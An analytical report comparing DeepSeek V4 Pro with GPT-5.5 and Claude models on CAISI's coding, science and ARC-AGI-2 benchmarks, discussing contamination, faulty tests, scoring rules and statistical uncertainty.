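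This could happen if V4 Pro lost its earlier reasoning during a task. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, the model keeps its reasoning from one step to the next when the agent returns command results in a dedicated tool format, but may not when the agent sends them as ordinary user messages. DeepSeek recommends switching reasoning off for agents that do this. AkitaOnRails' *LLM Coding Benchmark (May 2026)* (2026), a developer's comparison of coding models, could not measure V4 Pro in the coding agent OpenCode because the agent was incompatible with the model's reasoning mode.

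CAISI followed DeepSeek's recommendation for preserving the model's reasoning, so the match may well be a coincidence. However, CAISI's check on GPQA-Diamond could not have detected this kind of fault. Running V4 Pro on the same 489 problems in DeepSeek's agent would show how much of the 7 points comes from the setup.

GPT-5.5 might also score higher than 81.0% with a larger budget or its own developer's agent, so V4 Pro's 80.6% is not enough to conclude that the two models are level. There is probably no OpenAI figure to compare, because OpenAI said in February 2026, two months before it released GPT-5.5, that it had stopped reporting SWE-Bench Verified scores.

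### Remembered repairs and faulty tests

OpenAI abandoned the benchmark for two reasons. The first was contamination. The projects and their human-written fixes are public, so models were probably trained on many of the fixes.

To find out, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem. GPT-5 was given the problem and its official repair, and had 15 turns to draw out what the other model had memorized. Another model judged how much of the answer GPT-5 had not already given away. All three models could reproduce the official repair or exact details of the report for some problems. Given a few words from the Django login report, GPT-5.2 named the right function and reproduced the repair. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted, word for word, a programmer's comment from the code that another repair had removed.

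OpenAI did not test whether any DeepSeek model remembers the problems. Its method can show that a model remembers some of them, but it does not estimate how many points this adds to the model's score.

The second reason was that many tests were still unfair. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct repair did not need. One problem was to improve the diagrams produced by the code checker Pylint. Its tests looked for a function called get_annotation, which was not mentioned in the problem description, so a repair that used another name would fail. In a further 18.8%, the tests checked for features that were not in the description.

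These two faults make contamination more damaging, because a model that has memorized the official fix has also memorized the arbitrary name. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, it recalled that a later version of Django had introduced the option the tests required.

The audit also gives a rough upper limit for scores reached without memorized fixes. About 82 of the full 500 problems (16%) are faulty, so a model that solved all the fair problems and none of the faulty ones would score about 84%. The true limit could be a little higher, because CAISI dropped 11 problems and because a model can sometimes guess what a test requires. V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 both scored below 84%. But in July, CAISI measured 87.1% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 89.6% for Claude Mythos Preview, which would be hard to reach without remembering some of the fixes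 or making many lucky guesses.

Contamination could account for most or all of the 7-point gap between GPT-5.5 and V4 Pro, which is about 36 problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that seemed almost impossible. If GPT-5.5 has memorised the same repairs and V4 Pro has not, that would explain about 6 of the 7 points. As with the hacking challenges, memorisation could instead have favoured V4 Pro, and outsiders can't check. The gap on SWE-Bench Verified is therefore weak evidence about which model is better at programming.

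### Rewriting a program in another language

PortBench should suffer less from this problem because its tasks are unpublished. In May, CAISI promised a detailed description of the benchmark, but it seems not to have released one by early December 2026. The July report adds only a sentence on scoring. CAISI has not said which programs PortBench uses, how long they are, which languages they are written in or how many tasks there are.

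The closest public equivalent is *RepoMod-Bench* (Li, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built from 21 real projects. One of its smaller tasks is bcal, a command-line calculator for storage sizes. The model receives an empty folder and all 2,500 lines of the original program, written in C. It must write a version in another language, Go, that behaves identically, with the same commands, options and output. The instructions give the exact commands for building and running the new program, but the model chooses its internal structure.

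When the model has finished, the testers build the program and run 73 hidden tests on it. A test might run the calculator with certain numbers and options and compare the output with the original's. The tests use only the program's inputs and outputs, so they work for any programming language. Because the model doesn't know what the tests are, it cannot pass them all by imitating a few known examples.

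A PortBench task probably works similarly, since CAISI also gives the model an existing program and asks for a version in another language. CAISI has not said whether the model can run the original program to compare outputs, which would make the task much easier.

The score for a PortBench task is the percentage of hidden tests that the new program passes. Suppose a model rewrites three programs. The first passes all its tests, the second passes 150 of 200, and the third doesn't run. The model scores 100%, 75% and 0%, an average of 58%. Under the all-or-nothing rule of SWE-Bench Verified, it would have scored 33%.

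V4 Pro could therefore have scored 44% by producing many half-working programs, or a few perfect ones and many failures, so the score does not mean that it can rewrite 44% of programs correctly. The second outcome would be more useful to someone who needs a working replacement. CAISI's July report adds that the score is the "maximum" percentage passed, which suggests that CAISI kept the best of several versions or attempts, but the report does not say how many a model gets.

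V4 Pro's standard error of 5.4 points implies that its score is based on at most about 85 programs, compared with hundreds of problems in SWE-Bench Verified. For a given average, the standard error is largest when every program scores either 0% or 100%, and in that case an error of 5.4 points would mean about 85 programs. If some programs received partial scores, the number must be smaller.

That is enough to separate V4 Pro from the strongest models. GPT-5.5's lead is between 22 and 46 points, allowing two standard errors either way. CAISI has not published a standard error for Opus 4.6. If it is similar to Opus 4.8's 4.0 points, Opus 4.6's 16-point lead is about 2.4 times the standard error of the difference and unlikely to be chance. V4 Pro's lead of about 3 points over GPT-5.4 mini is smaller than the standard error of that difference, so PortBench can't show which is better.

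The next table adds the three models that CAISI tested in July. The last column shows how many points each model lost between the two benchmarks.

| Model | SWE-Bench Verified | PortBench | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 89.6% | 80.1% | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 60.7% | 26 |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% | 78.0% | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79% | 60% | 19 |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.3% | 41.7% | 34 |
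| V4 Pro | 73.6% | 43.8% | 30 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73% | 41% | 32 |

V4 Pro's large drop is not unusual, as GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.4 mini have almost the same pair of scores. GPT-5.5 is the exception, dropping only 3 points. Opus 4.8 fixed more bugs than GPT-5.5 but did far worse at rewriting programs, so the two benchmarks rank the models differently.

### Possible reasons for the larger gap

V4 Pro trails GPT-5.5 by much more on PortBench than on SWE-Bench Verified. It is unlikely that the main reason is that V4 Pro remembers more of the SWE-Bench Verified repairs and PortBench shows its real level. Suppose that without memory, each model would score the same on SWE-Bench Verified as on PortBench. GPT-5.5 would then need to remember the repairs for about 14% of the problems to get from 78% to 81%, and V4 Pro would need to remember about 53% to get from 44% to 74%.

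GPT-5.4 mini would need about 54%. Smaller models generally remember less of their training data, so there is no obvious reason for it to remember four times as many repairs as GPT-5.5. Rewriting programs is probably harder than fixing bugs for all the weaker models, with or without contamination.

Memorization may also affect PortBench scores to some extent. If its programs are open source, models may have read the original code in training, and some of the programs may already have versions in the target language. For example, the data-processing tool jq is written in C and has a well-known Go version called gojq. Li and colleagues use this pair as one of their tasks.

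Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2026), in *ProgramBench*, found no consistent effect from remembered code. They asked nine models to rebuild 200 programs from the finished program and its manual, without the source code. They then repeated the test, requiring a different programming language from the original so that models could not simply copy code from memory. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 scored clearly lower, but the three GPT models each improved by 4.2 points. Memory effects of that size could change the 34-point PortBench gap by a few points, but could hardly explain all of it.

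Program length is a more likely explanation. In Li and colleagues' tests, the average pass rate was 91.3% for projects of up to 10,000 lines and 15.3% for those over 50,000. Bug repairs are usually small changes to code that already works, but to rewrite a program, a model has to understand all of it and keep hundreds of details consistent across many files. Two models could therefore be equally good at short tasks and differ widely on long ones.

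DeepSeek's own results fit this explanation. V4 Pro scored 93.5% on LiveCodeBench, a set of short, self-contained programming problems, ahead of Opus 4.6 at 88.8%. On SWE Multilingual, a set of bug repairs in several languages, it scored 76.2%, just behind Opus 4.6 at 77.5%. V4 Pro's weakness on PortBench is therefore unlikely to come from poor coding in general or from unfamiliarity with languages other than Python. In AISI's tests, V4 Pro also did relatively worse on long hacking tasks than on short ones.

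CAISI's token budget may add to the difficulty. A program of 10,000 lines is very roughly 100,000 tokens long. Reading it once and writing a new version would use about 125,000 of the 1 million weighted tokens. If the work took 300 steps with a conversation averaging 100,000 tokens, rereading the conversation at each step would use another 600,000. The model would have less than 300,000 left for reasoning and corrections. A stronger model may need fewer attempts, so a fixed budget can make a moderate difference in skill produce a large difference in score.

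Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, in which models rebuild whole programs without seeing the source code, allows a much larger budget. Its current rules permit 10 billion tokens per attempt, using an agent based on the same ReAct program as CAISI's. Claude Opus 4.7 worked on a 16,000-line program for 14 hours, at a cost of $251, and its version passed all but one of 2,001 tests. A million output tokens from V4 Pro cost $3.48 at launch. PortBench measures what a model can do with a modest budget, and nobody has published a test of how V4 Pro's score would change with a larger one.

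The agent could also matter more here than for bug repairs. Li and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 had an average pass rate of 30.4% in OpenAI's Codex and 43.0% in OpenCode, while Claude Opus 4.5 scored 48.2% in Anthropic's Claude Code and 42.0% in OpenCode. Changing the agent therefore shifted scores by 6 to 13 points, and the developer's own agent was not always the better one. If V4 Pro performed unusually badly in CAISI's agent, the true gap might be closer to 20 points than to 34, which would still be large.

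### V4 Pro on other software tests

Other groups' results could show whether PortBench is typical, but neither Li and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues, who ran the most similar tests, included V4 Pro. ProgramBench's results are consistent with CAISI's for two of the comparison models. Opus 4.6 wrote programs that passed at least 95% of the tests on 2.5% of tasks, and GPT-5.4 mini did so on none. Opus 4.6 also averaged 260 model calls per task, compared with 18 for GPT-5.4 mini.

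DeepSeek reported that V4 Pro scored 55.4% on SWE-Bench Pro, Scale AI's harder successor to SWE-Bench Verified, compared with 57.3% for Opus 4.6 and 57.7% for GPT-5.4. The benchmark has 731 public problems, so a difference of 2 points could easily be due to chance. In DeepSeek's table, the open-weight Chinese models Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 scored slightly higher than all three, at 58.6% and 58.4%.

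However, SWE-Bench Pro has some of the same faults as its predecessor. OpenAI recommended it in February 2026 and withdrew the recommendation on 8 July, as The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* reported. OpenAI had audited the benchmark in between, and its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the problems are broken, most often because the tests are too strict or too lax, or the instructions leave out something the tests require. Some models had also copied solutions from the projects' stored history, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. V4 Pro's near-tie with the American models on this benchmark is therefore weak evidence that it is their equal.

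CodeAgentBench's *SWE-Bench-Pro agent results* (2026), an independent leaderboard, gives some idea of V4 Pro's reliability. It covers 151 of the problems, with three attempts at each. V4 Pro, running in OpenCode, solved 48 at least once but only 28 in all three attempts. The best entry, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, solved 57 at least once. These results should be treated with some caution because CodeAgentBench is a small project and its labels leave some doubt about whether the model was V4 Pro or the smaller V4 Flash.

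DeepSWE, a benchmark from the company Datacurve, shows a far larger gap than any of these. Datacurve wrote 113 new tasks instead of taking them from existing repairs, and never added the solutions to the public projects, as Epoch AI explains. The tasks require about five times as much code as those in SWE-Bench Pro but have shorter instructions. Datacurve also wrote the tests by hand. In the company's own audit, these tests rejected 1.1% of correct solutions, compared with 24% for the tests in SWE-Bench Pro, according to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*.

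V4 Pro solved 8% of the DeepSWE tasks, GPT-5.4 mini solved 24% and GPT-5.5 solved 70%, according to the copy of Datacurve's results in Machine Herald (2026), an AI-written news site. V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by 62 points, almost twice the gap on PortBench. Both benchmarks use unpublished or new tasks that require a lot of code, so the DeepSWE result makes it less likely that PortBench's result is a fluke.

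The 8% score on DeepSWE may be too low. V4 Pro matched GPT-5.4 mini on CAISI's two benchmarks but solved a third as many tasks on DeepSWE. All the models ran in the same simple agent, mini-SWE-agent. If Datacurve's version of that agent returned results as user messages, the low score might reflect the reasoning problem that DeepSeek warned about. DeepSeek later reported 62.7% on DeepSWE for the August version of V4 Pro, a figure that SemiAnalysis lists. Such a large gain in four months would be remarkable for an update to the same model, so part of it probably comes from a different setup.

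DeepSeek also tested V4 Pro on 30 tasks selected from about 200 that its own engineers supplied, which included adding features, fixing bugs and reorganising existing code. V4 Pro solved 67%, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 47% and Claude Opus 4.5 at 70%. With only 30 tasks, the standard error on V4 Pro's score is almost 9 points, so even its 20-point lead over Sonnet 4.5 could be chance. In a survey of 85 DeepSeek developers and researchers who used V4 Pro for coding, 52% said it was ready to be their main coding model and another 39% leaned towards yes. They complained about trivial mistakes, misread instructions and too much deliberation, which would be a disadvantage under a fixed token budget like CAISI's.

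## Natural sciences: expert questions in physics, chemistry and biology

V4 Pro came much closer to GPT-5.5 in science than in hacking or rewriting programs. It scored 90% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test, and 74% on FrontierScience, where the model has to produce the answer itself. GPT-5.5 was about 5 points ahead on both, and Opus 4.6 scored about the same as V4 Pro. On most of the harder science tests that other groups have used, V4 Pro was further behind GPT-5.5.

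The table includes the three other models that CAISI tested in July.

| Model | GPQA-Diamond | FrontierScience |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 95.5% | 79.0% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 92.9% | 83.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 91.4% | 74.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 72% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 90.9% | 79.5% |
| V4 Pro | 90.4% | 73.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 87% | 74% |

### GPQA-Diamond: multiple-choice questions for specialists

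GPQA stands for "Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A", where "Google-proof" means that a search engine should be of little help. Experts in biology, physics and chemistry wrote its 448 questions. Each question has four possible answers, so a model that guesses will get about 25% right.

*Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that skilled people from other fields answered only 34% of GPQA questions correctly, even though they could use the web freely and spent more than half an hour on each. Experts who had or were studying for a PhD in the relevant field got 65% right.

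GPQA-Diamond is a 198-question subset of GPQA, limited to questions that both expert reviewers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. The first condition removes many questions with a faulty answer key, and the second removes easy ones. OpenAI uses 70% as the human expert score, while labindex, an unsigned index of AI benchmarks, gives 81.3%. All four models in CAISI's May comparison scored above both figures.

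In one GPQA physics question, the solver has to pick the set of matrices that describes a process randomly disturbing the state of a quantum system. Someone who knows which conditions every valid set must meet can find the answer by elimination instead of doing the obvious long calculation. A multiple-choice question can therefore be easier than the same question without options.

### Can GPQA-Diamond still separate the models?

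CAISI's percentages correspond to 189 correct answers for GPT-5.5 and 179 for V4 Pro, a difference of ten questions. Opus 4.6 answered one or two more questions correctly than V4 Pro, which is not a meaningful difference, and GPT-5.4 mini answered six or seven fewer.

GPT-5.5 scored 5.1 points higher than V4 Pro, and the standard error of the difference is 2.6. If the models were equally good, a gap this large would occur by chance about 5% of the time. That calculation treats the two scores as independent, but both models answered the same questions, so the probability depends on how much their errors overlap. It would be about 1 in 500 if V4 Pro also missed all nine questions that GPT-5.5 missed, and about 1 in 11 if the models missed entirely different questions. CAISI has not published the individual answers, so outsiders can't determine the overlap.

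Artificial Analysis, an independent model-testing company, found a smaller gap. GPT-5.5 scored 93.5%, according to labindex, and V4 Pro scored 91%, according to Doubleword's *DeepSeek V4 Pro*.

A bigger problem is that GPQA-Diamond no longer shows differences between models that are obvious on other tests. Claude Opus 4.8 beat V4 Pro by 17 points on PortBench, the program-rewriting test, but answered only one more question correctly on GPQA-Diamond. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports the same pattern for newer models. Claude Opus 5 scores 93.4% on GPQA-Diamond and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 94.1%, but on Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder test, Opus 5 leads by 56.3% to 44.5%.

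The top scores have also almost stopped rising. OpenAI's much newer GPT-6 Astra has the best result in Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, at 96.3%, less than a point above CAISI's figure for GPT-5.5. The testing company Vals AI no longer runs the benchmark on new models because it is saturated (Vals AI, *GPQA Diamond*).

Flawed questions are one likely reason. According to labindex, Epoch AI estimates that 5 to 10% of the questions (10 to 20) are invalid, which would put the highest meaningful score at around 95%. V4 Pro missed 19 in total, so some of those misses may be correct answers to bad questions or reasonable answers to unclear ones.

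*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) used a statistical model to find possibly faulty questions, those on which stronger models tend to disagree with the official answer. It flagged 6 of the 165 GPQA-Diamond questions it covered, or about 4%. Even these may not be faulty, because a well-designed wrong option can produce the same pattern if stronger models know enough to find it plausible.

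GPT-5.5 missed only nine questions, so if Epoch AI's estimate is right, it must have given the official answer to at least one invalid question and possibly to many. It may have guessed, learned the answer in training (the questions are public), or inferred what the author meant. For example, the question about the quantum process wrongly describes the matrices as belonging to a state, but an expert can still tell which answer the author intended. Above about 95%, a higher score may reflect this kind of skill more than better scientific ability.

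GPQA-Diamond is still useful for identifying clearly weaker models, such as GPT-4, which scored 39% on GPQA when the benchmark came out in 2023. GPQA-Diamond was also a sensible choice for CAISI's configuration check, since V4 Pro scores far lower without reasoning. However, CAISI could not have used it to distinguish "max" effort from "high", because the two differ by only a point in DeepSeek's results.

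### FrontierScience: olympiad problems and research problems

OpenAI released the FrontierScience benchmark in December 2025 because models had become too good at tests like GPQA. The paper *FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the benchmark's two tracks. The olympiad track has 100 public questions and the research track has 60. OpenAI keeps several hundred more unpublished to check whether models have memorised the public ones.

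Forty-two former medallists and national coaches wrote the olympiad questions, which are at least as hard as those at international science olympiads for school students. One physics question concerns two bodies that circle each other at a distance R, like the Sun and a planet. The model has to find the point on the far side of the heavier body where a small third object would keep its position relative to both. The answer is R(1 + 5α/12) from the centre of mass, where α is the lighter body's share of the total mass, assumed to be small. There are no options to choose from, so a guess is very unlikely to be right.

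The research questions come from 45 scientists, ranging from doctoral students to professors. Each is meant to resemble part of a real research project and to take at least three to five hours. One example in OpenAI's *Evaluating AI’s ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025) is about phthalocyanines, a family of dyes. The model must explain how changing certain nitrogen atoms in the ring of a nickel-containing phthalocyanine affects its electronic structure, colour and reactivity, and how chemists can make that change.

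Another AI model marks the answers. It checks whether each olympiad answer is equivalent to the official one. It marks each research answer out of 10 using a marking scheme, and an answer needs 7 points to count as a success. In the phthalocyanine example, one point is for describing the reaction that joins four building blocks and explaining how the size of the positive ions present affects it.

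### CAISI used only the olympiad questions

CAISI ran only the olympiad track of FrontierScience, according to the July appendix. In May, it had described FrontierScience as a benchmark of olympiad problems and "PhD-level, open-ended problems", so a reader could easily conclude that V4 Pro had solved about three-quarters of a set that included research problems.

The July appendix describes the July runs, but the May scores almost certainly come from the same track, because the May and July figures match. All the standard errors published in July are also consistent with 200 answers, which would be two attempts at each of the 100 olympiad questions.

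The difference matters because models do far worse on the research track:

| Model | Olympiad track | Research track |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 77% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 72% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 71% | 18% |
| Grok 4 | 66% | 16% |

The figures for GPT-5.2 are OpenAI's, and those for Opus 4.5 and Grok 4 come from The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 tops OpenAI's new FrontierScience test but struggles with real research problems*. For Opus 4.6, the olympiad score is CAISI's and the research score is from Wizwand's *Scientific research reasoning on FrontierScience Research*, a leaderboard that collects published results. The Opus 4.6 figures also rule out a combined olympiad and research score in May. If Opus 4.6 solved 23% of the 60 research questions, or 14, even a perfect score on the 100 olympiad questions would have given it only 114 out of 160, or 71%, which is below the 72% CAISI reported.

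CAISI has published no research-track score for V4 Pro, but other open models' results suggest that it might have been further behind on that track. Wizwand lists 11.7% for Qwen3.5-397B and 8.3% for GLM-5.0, both Chinese open-weight models. These scores are around half or less of those of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. This is only weak evidence about V4 Pro, because GLM-5.0 is two versions older than GLM-5.2, which did slightly better than V4 Pro on the olympiad track. Not all Chinese models do poorly on these questions, since the highest score on the list, 33.4%, belongs to ByteDance's closed model Seed-2.0-Pro.

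On the olympiad questions, GPT-5.5 led V4 Pro by 5.5 points, with a standard error of 4.2. Two equally good models would differ by at least this much about one time in five. The uncertainty is probably larger than that, because asking the same question twice provides less information than asking two different ones. V4 Pro's lead of 1 or 2 points over Opus 4.6 and its half-point difference from GPT-5.4 mini are both well within the error.

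OpenAI's way of choosing questions may also have lowered its own models' scores. Wang and colleagues first tried their questions on internal OpenAI models and replaced or changed those the models could solve, so they expect the benchmark to be biased against these models. GPT-5.5 came later, but if it shares some weaknesses with the earlier models, its real lead could be larger than 5.5 points. The same applies to GPT-5.4 mini.

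The best of CAISI's seven models scored 83% on FrontierScience, which leaves more room for improvement than GPQA-Diamond does. But FrontierScience separates the models only slightly better, because 100 questions are too few to measure 5-point differences reliably. Nobody has published human scores on it.

### Results on harder science tests

Humanity's Last Exam is a collection of very difficult questions from many subjects, including the sciences. It is much larger and much less saturated than GPQA-Diamond. A recent study took 202 questions from its physics section alone, more than GPQA-Diamond has in total.

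V4 Pro scored 37.7% on it in DeepSeek's own tests. *DeepSeek-V4* lists slightly higher scores for Opus 4.6 (40.0%) and GPT-5.4 (39.8%). When the models could search the web and run code, V4 Pro scored 48.2%, Opus 4.6 53.1% and GPT-5.4 52.0%. The tools helped V4 Pro least, so its gap to the other two grew from about 2 points to 4 or 5.

GPT-5.5's lead is less certain. *How OpenAI's recently released GPT-5.5 stacks up with Anthropic's gated Claude Mythos* (Buntz, 2026) gives it 41.4% without tools, about 4 points above DeepSeek's figure for V4 Pro. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 44% for GPT-5.5 and, according to Doubleword, 34% for V4 Pro. The 10-point gap is the better estimate because one organisation tested both models. It is about twice the gap on either of CAISI's science tests.

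Artificial Analysis found an even larger difference on CritPt, a set of 70 research-level physics problems. GPT-5.5 scored 27% and V4 Pro about 10%. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, since its standard error is at most about 6.5 points.

Both benchmarks have serious faults. *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* casts doubt on almost a third of the answers in those two subjects. It notes that the original reviewers did not have to check the question writer's full reasoning if this would take more than five minutes.

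The physics questions have similar problems. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists check whether models' apparent failures were real mistakes or were due to wrong official answers, unclear questions or a grader that had rejected correct answers. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, they kept 116 of the 202 questions, and GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 47% to 79%. On CritPt, its score rose from 32% to 88% on the 54 problems they kept.

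Most of the CritPt increase was unrelated to bad questions. The physicists had no access to the official solutions, so they worked out their own, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83% against these before anyone changed the problems. V4 Pro's 10% and GPT-5.5's 27% therefore probably greatly understate how much physics the models can do.

The gap between them could still be real. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro also improved in the new CritPt evaluation, but only from 18% to 55%, so its distance from GPT-5.6 Sol grew from 15 points to 33, part of which bad grading had hidden. The corrected scores for Humanity's Last Exam are less informative about gaps, because Ansari and colleagues looked for flaws only in questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Removing the flawed ones was bound to help GPT-5.6 Sol most. V4 Pro's corrected score on either benchmark is unknown because the study did not include it.

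The gap is smaller on a chemistry test, *onepot-Bench 0* (2026), in which models predict the outcomes of eight types of reaction. V4 Pro averaged 52% and GPT-5.5 56%, although GPT-5.5 was running at low effort. The newer GPT-5.6 Sol also averaged 52%. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models, scored 50%, so the test hardly separates V4 Pro from much weaker models either. The Claude Opus models did best, with 60 to 62% for Opus 4.8 and up to 65% for Opus 5.

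The August version of V4 Pro seems to have narrowed the gap somewhat. DeepSeek's report on V4.1-Flash gives V4 Pro 92.4% on GPQA-Diamond and 42.7% on the text-only questions of Humanity's Last Exam, 2 and 5 points higher than DeepSeek reported for the April version. The second comparison is inexact if the April score included questions with images. By then the leading models had improved too. Claude Opus 5.5 has the top score in Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam*, at 61.4%.

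## Abstract reasoning: inferring rules from picture puzzles

CAISI's only test of abstract reasoning was ARC-AGI-2, a set of picture puzzles. GPT-5.5 scored 79%, Opus 4.6 scored 63% and V4 Pro scored 46%. GPT-5.4 mini has no score. V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by 33 points, about as much as on PortBench, although the puzzles require no programming, scientific knowledge or tools.

### How a puzzle works

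ARC stands for "Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus". According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), François Chollet introduced the first version in 2019 to measure how efficiently a system learns new skills. Each puzzle, or task, consists of grids of coloured cells, at most 30 by 30, with ten possible colours. The solver usually sees two to five examples, each showing a grid before and after a change. The solver then has to produce the changed version of a new grid, with every cell correct.

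In a small invented puzzle, each example shows a grid before and after a change. In the first, a green cell moves from the middle of an otherwise empty row of five to the left end. In the second, a magenta cell moves from the middle to the right end. The third has a green cell in one row and a magenta cell in another, and each moves to the same side as before. The rule seems to be that green moves left and magenta moves right.

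The new grid has two green cells in the same row, which never happened in the examples. The most natural answer is to put them side by side at the left end, but the second cell might instead land on top of the first, leaving only one. Some real tasks are similarly ambiguous, which is one reason the official rules allow two attempts, according to ARC Prize (2025).

A language model can do this without seeing a picture because the official test program sends the grids as lists of numbers. The green cell's row might be 0 0 3 0 0 before the change and 3 0 0 0 0 after.

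Real ARC-AGI-2 tasks are harder. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) describes one in which the solver crops the grid to a framed area, resizes the coloured shapes and fits them into holes of the same shape. In another, the solver uses small rectangles with holes as a key, giving each shape the colour of the rectangle with the same number of holes. AI models in early 2025 were especially poor at treating part of a picture as a symbol, combining several rules, and applying a rule differently depending on context.

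### How people did on the puzzles

The designers wanted tasks that ordinary people can solve without training. They wrote more tasks than they needed and tested them on 407 people, who received at least $115 for a 90-minute session and $5 for each task they solved. They kept a task only if at least two people solved at least one of its test grids within two attempts. They also removed tasks that computers had solved in a 2020 contest, mostly by trying huge numbers of possible rules.

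ARC Prize gives the human score as 100%, which means only that at least two testers solved each task. The designers guaranteed this score by dropping tasks that fewer than two testers solved. The average tester scored 60%, according to the launch announcement. Chollet and colleagues later put the success rate at 66% across all attempts at test grids and 75% when averaged task by task.

These figures probably understate what people can do, because the testers worked under time pressure and earned more by moving on from a hard task. They spent an average of 2.7 minutes on each task. But the designers looked for tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI, so a model that scores below the average tester here may still reason better than that tester on other problems.

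### What the models scored

CAISI used a set of 120 tasks, so the scores correspond to about 95 tasks for GPT-5.5, 76 for Opus 4.6 and 55 for V4 Pro. CAISI has published no standard errors for this benchmark, but the usual formula for tasks marked right or wrong gives an error of about 6 points on the difference between two models. GPT-5.5's lead over V4 Pro is more than five times that error and Opus 4.6's 17-point lead is 2.7 times it, so both leads are unlikely to be due to chance.

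The agent software may have lowered V4 Pro's scores in the software and hacking tests, but it can't have caused the low score on ARC-AGI-2, which is not an agentic test.

CAISI's table lists four models but gives ARC-AGI-2 scores for only three. GPT-5.4 mini has no score, but copies of the table that lose the empty cell can make it look as if the model scored 63%. A Hacker News reader, ollin, posted a copy that keeps the columns aligned and has a dash under GPT-5.4 mini. CAISI has not described the technical problem with that model's run.

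V4 Pro's rank against GPT-5.4 mini in this domain is therefore unknown. Either could be ahead, since the two models were within 3 points of each other on six of the other eight benchmarks. ARC Prize had tested GPT-5.4 mini by March 2026, according to a saved copy of its leaderboard in Longterm Wiki's *ARC Prize*, but there seems to be no official score for the April version of V4 Pro to compare it with.

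### What "semi-private" means

ARC-AGI-2 has three test sets of 120 tasks each. Anyone can download the public set. Only a few trusted people can access the private set, which is used to award prizes in an annual competition. CAISI used the semi-private set, which ARC Prize uses for its official scores of commercial models.

Testing a closed model requires sending the tasks to the servers of the company that runs it. ARC Prize requires these companies to agree not to keep the data, so they should not have trained on the tasks, but it acknowledges that some of the data may leak over time.

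CAISI does not explain why it still counts the set as uncontaminated. The likely reason is that the tasks are unpublished, so a model can't learn them from the internet as it can the GPQA questions. But the set's owner admits that it may leak, so "uncontaminated" is a little too strong.

Any leak of the tasks would probably have helped the American models more than V4 Pro. By March 2026, ARC Prize had tested dozens of versions and settings of OpenAI and Anthropic models, but only a few DeepSeek models. CAISI ran V4 Pro on its own servers, so DeepSeek did not see the tasks through that test.

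ARC Prize checks for leaks by comparing scores on the public and semi-private sets, which are about equally hard. A model that has memorised the public answers should do better on the public set. DeepSeek's smaller V4 Flash shows no sign of this. According to ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* (2026), it solved about 60% of the public tasks and scored 61.4% on the semi-private set. However, the comparison would not detect a model that had memorised both sets.

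### CAISI's scores and the official ones

ARC Prize's official scores are about 6 points higher than CAISI's for the two models that both organisations tested.

| Model | CAISI | ARC Prize |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 79% | 85.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 63% | 69.2% |
| V4 Pro, April version | 46% | no score found |
| V4 Pro, August version | not tested | 61.3% |

The official score for GPT-5.5 comes from *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards for coding, visual puzzles*. The official score for Opus 4.6 comes from AI Stats' *ARC-AGI-2*, an index of benchmark results. ARC Prize ran Opus 4.6 at "high" effort for that score, while CAISI ran it at "max". The figure for the August version of V4 Pro is in ARC Prize's *Results*.

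CAISI averages its results across tasks, while ARC Prize combines them differently. The method can change the score because some tasks have more than one test grid. In the human trials, 68% of tasks had one and almost all the others had two. Suppose a benchmark has two tasks, one with a single test grid and one with two, and a model solves the single grid and one of the pair. It scores 75% if each task counts equally and a half-solved task earns half a point, 67% if each grid counts equally, and 50% if a task counts only when all its grids are correct.

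The official scores look like an average across tasks with partial credit. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6's official 60.42% is 72.5 out of 120. CAISI's scores would be lower if it gave no partial credit, or if it allowed one attempt per grid instead of two. CAISI has not said which rules it followed.

Whatever the cause, it seems to have affected GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 equally, because they are 16 points apart on both scales. This is useful evidence that CAISI ran the test properly. In the same comment, ollin noted that sceptics could dismiss a US government finding that American models do best on tests only the government can run. That objection is weaker here than for PortBench because ARC Prize is an independent nonprofit that tests models itself, though some of its donors are AI companies.

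There is no such check for V4 Pro. If its official score were also 6 points higher than CAISI's, it would be about 52%, and the August version's 61.3% would be an improvement of about 9 points. This estimate is rough because ARC Prize runs each test only once and each score has a standard error of around 4 points.

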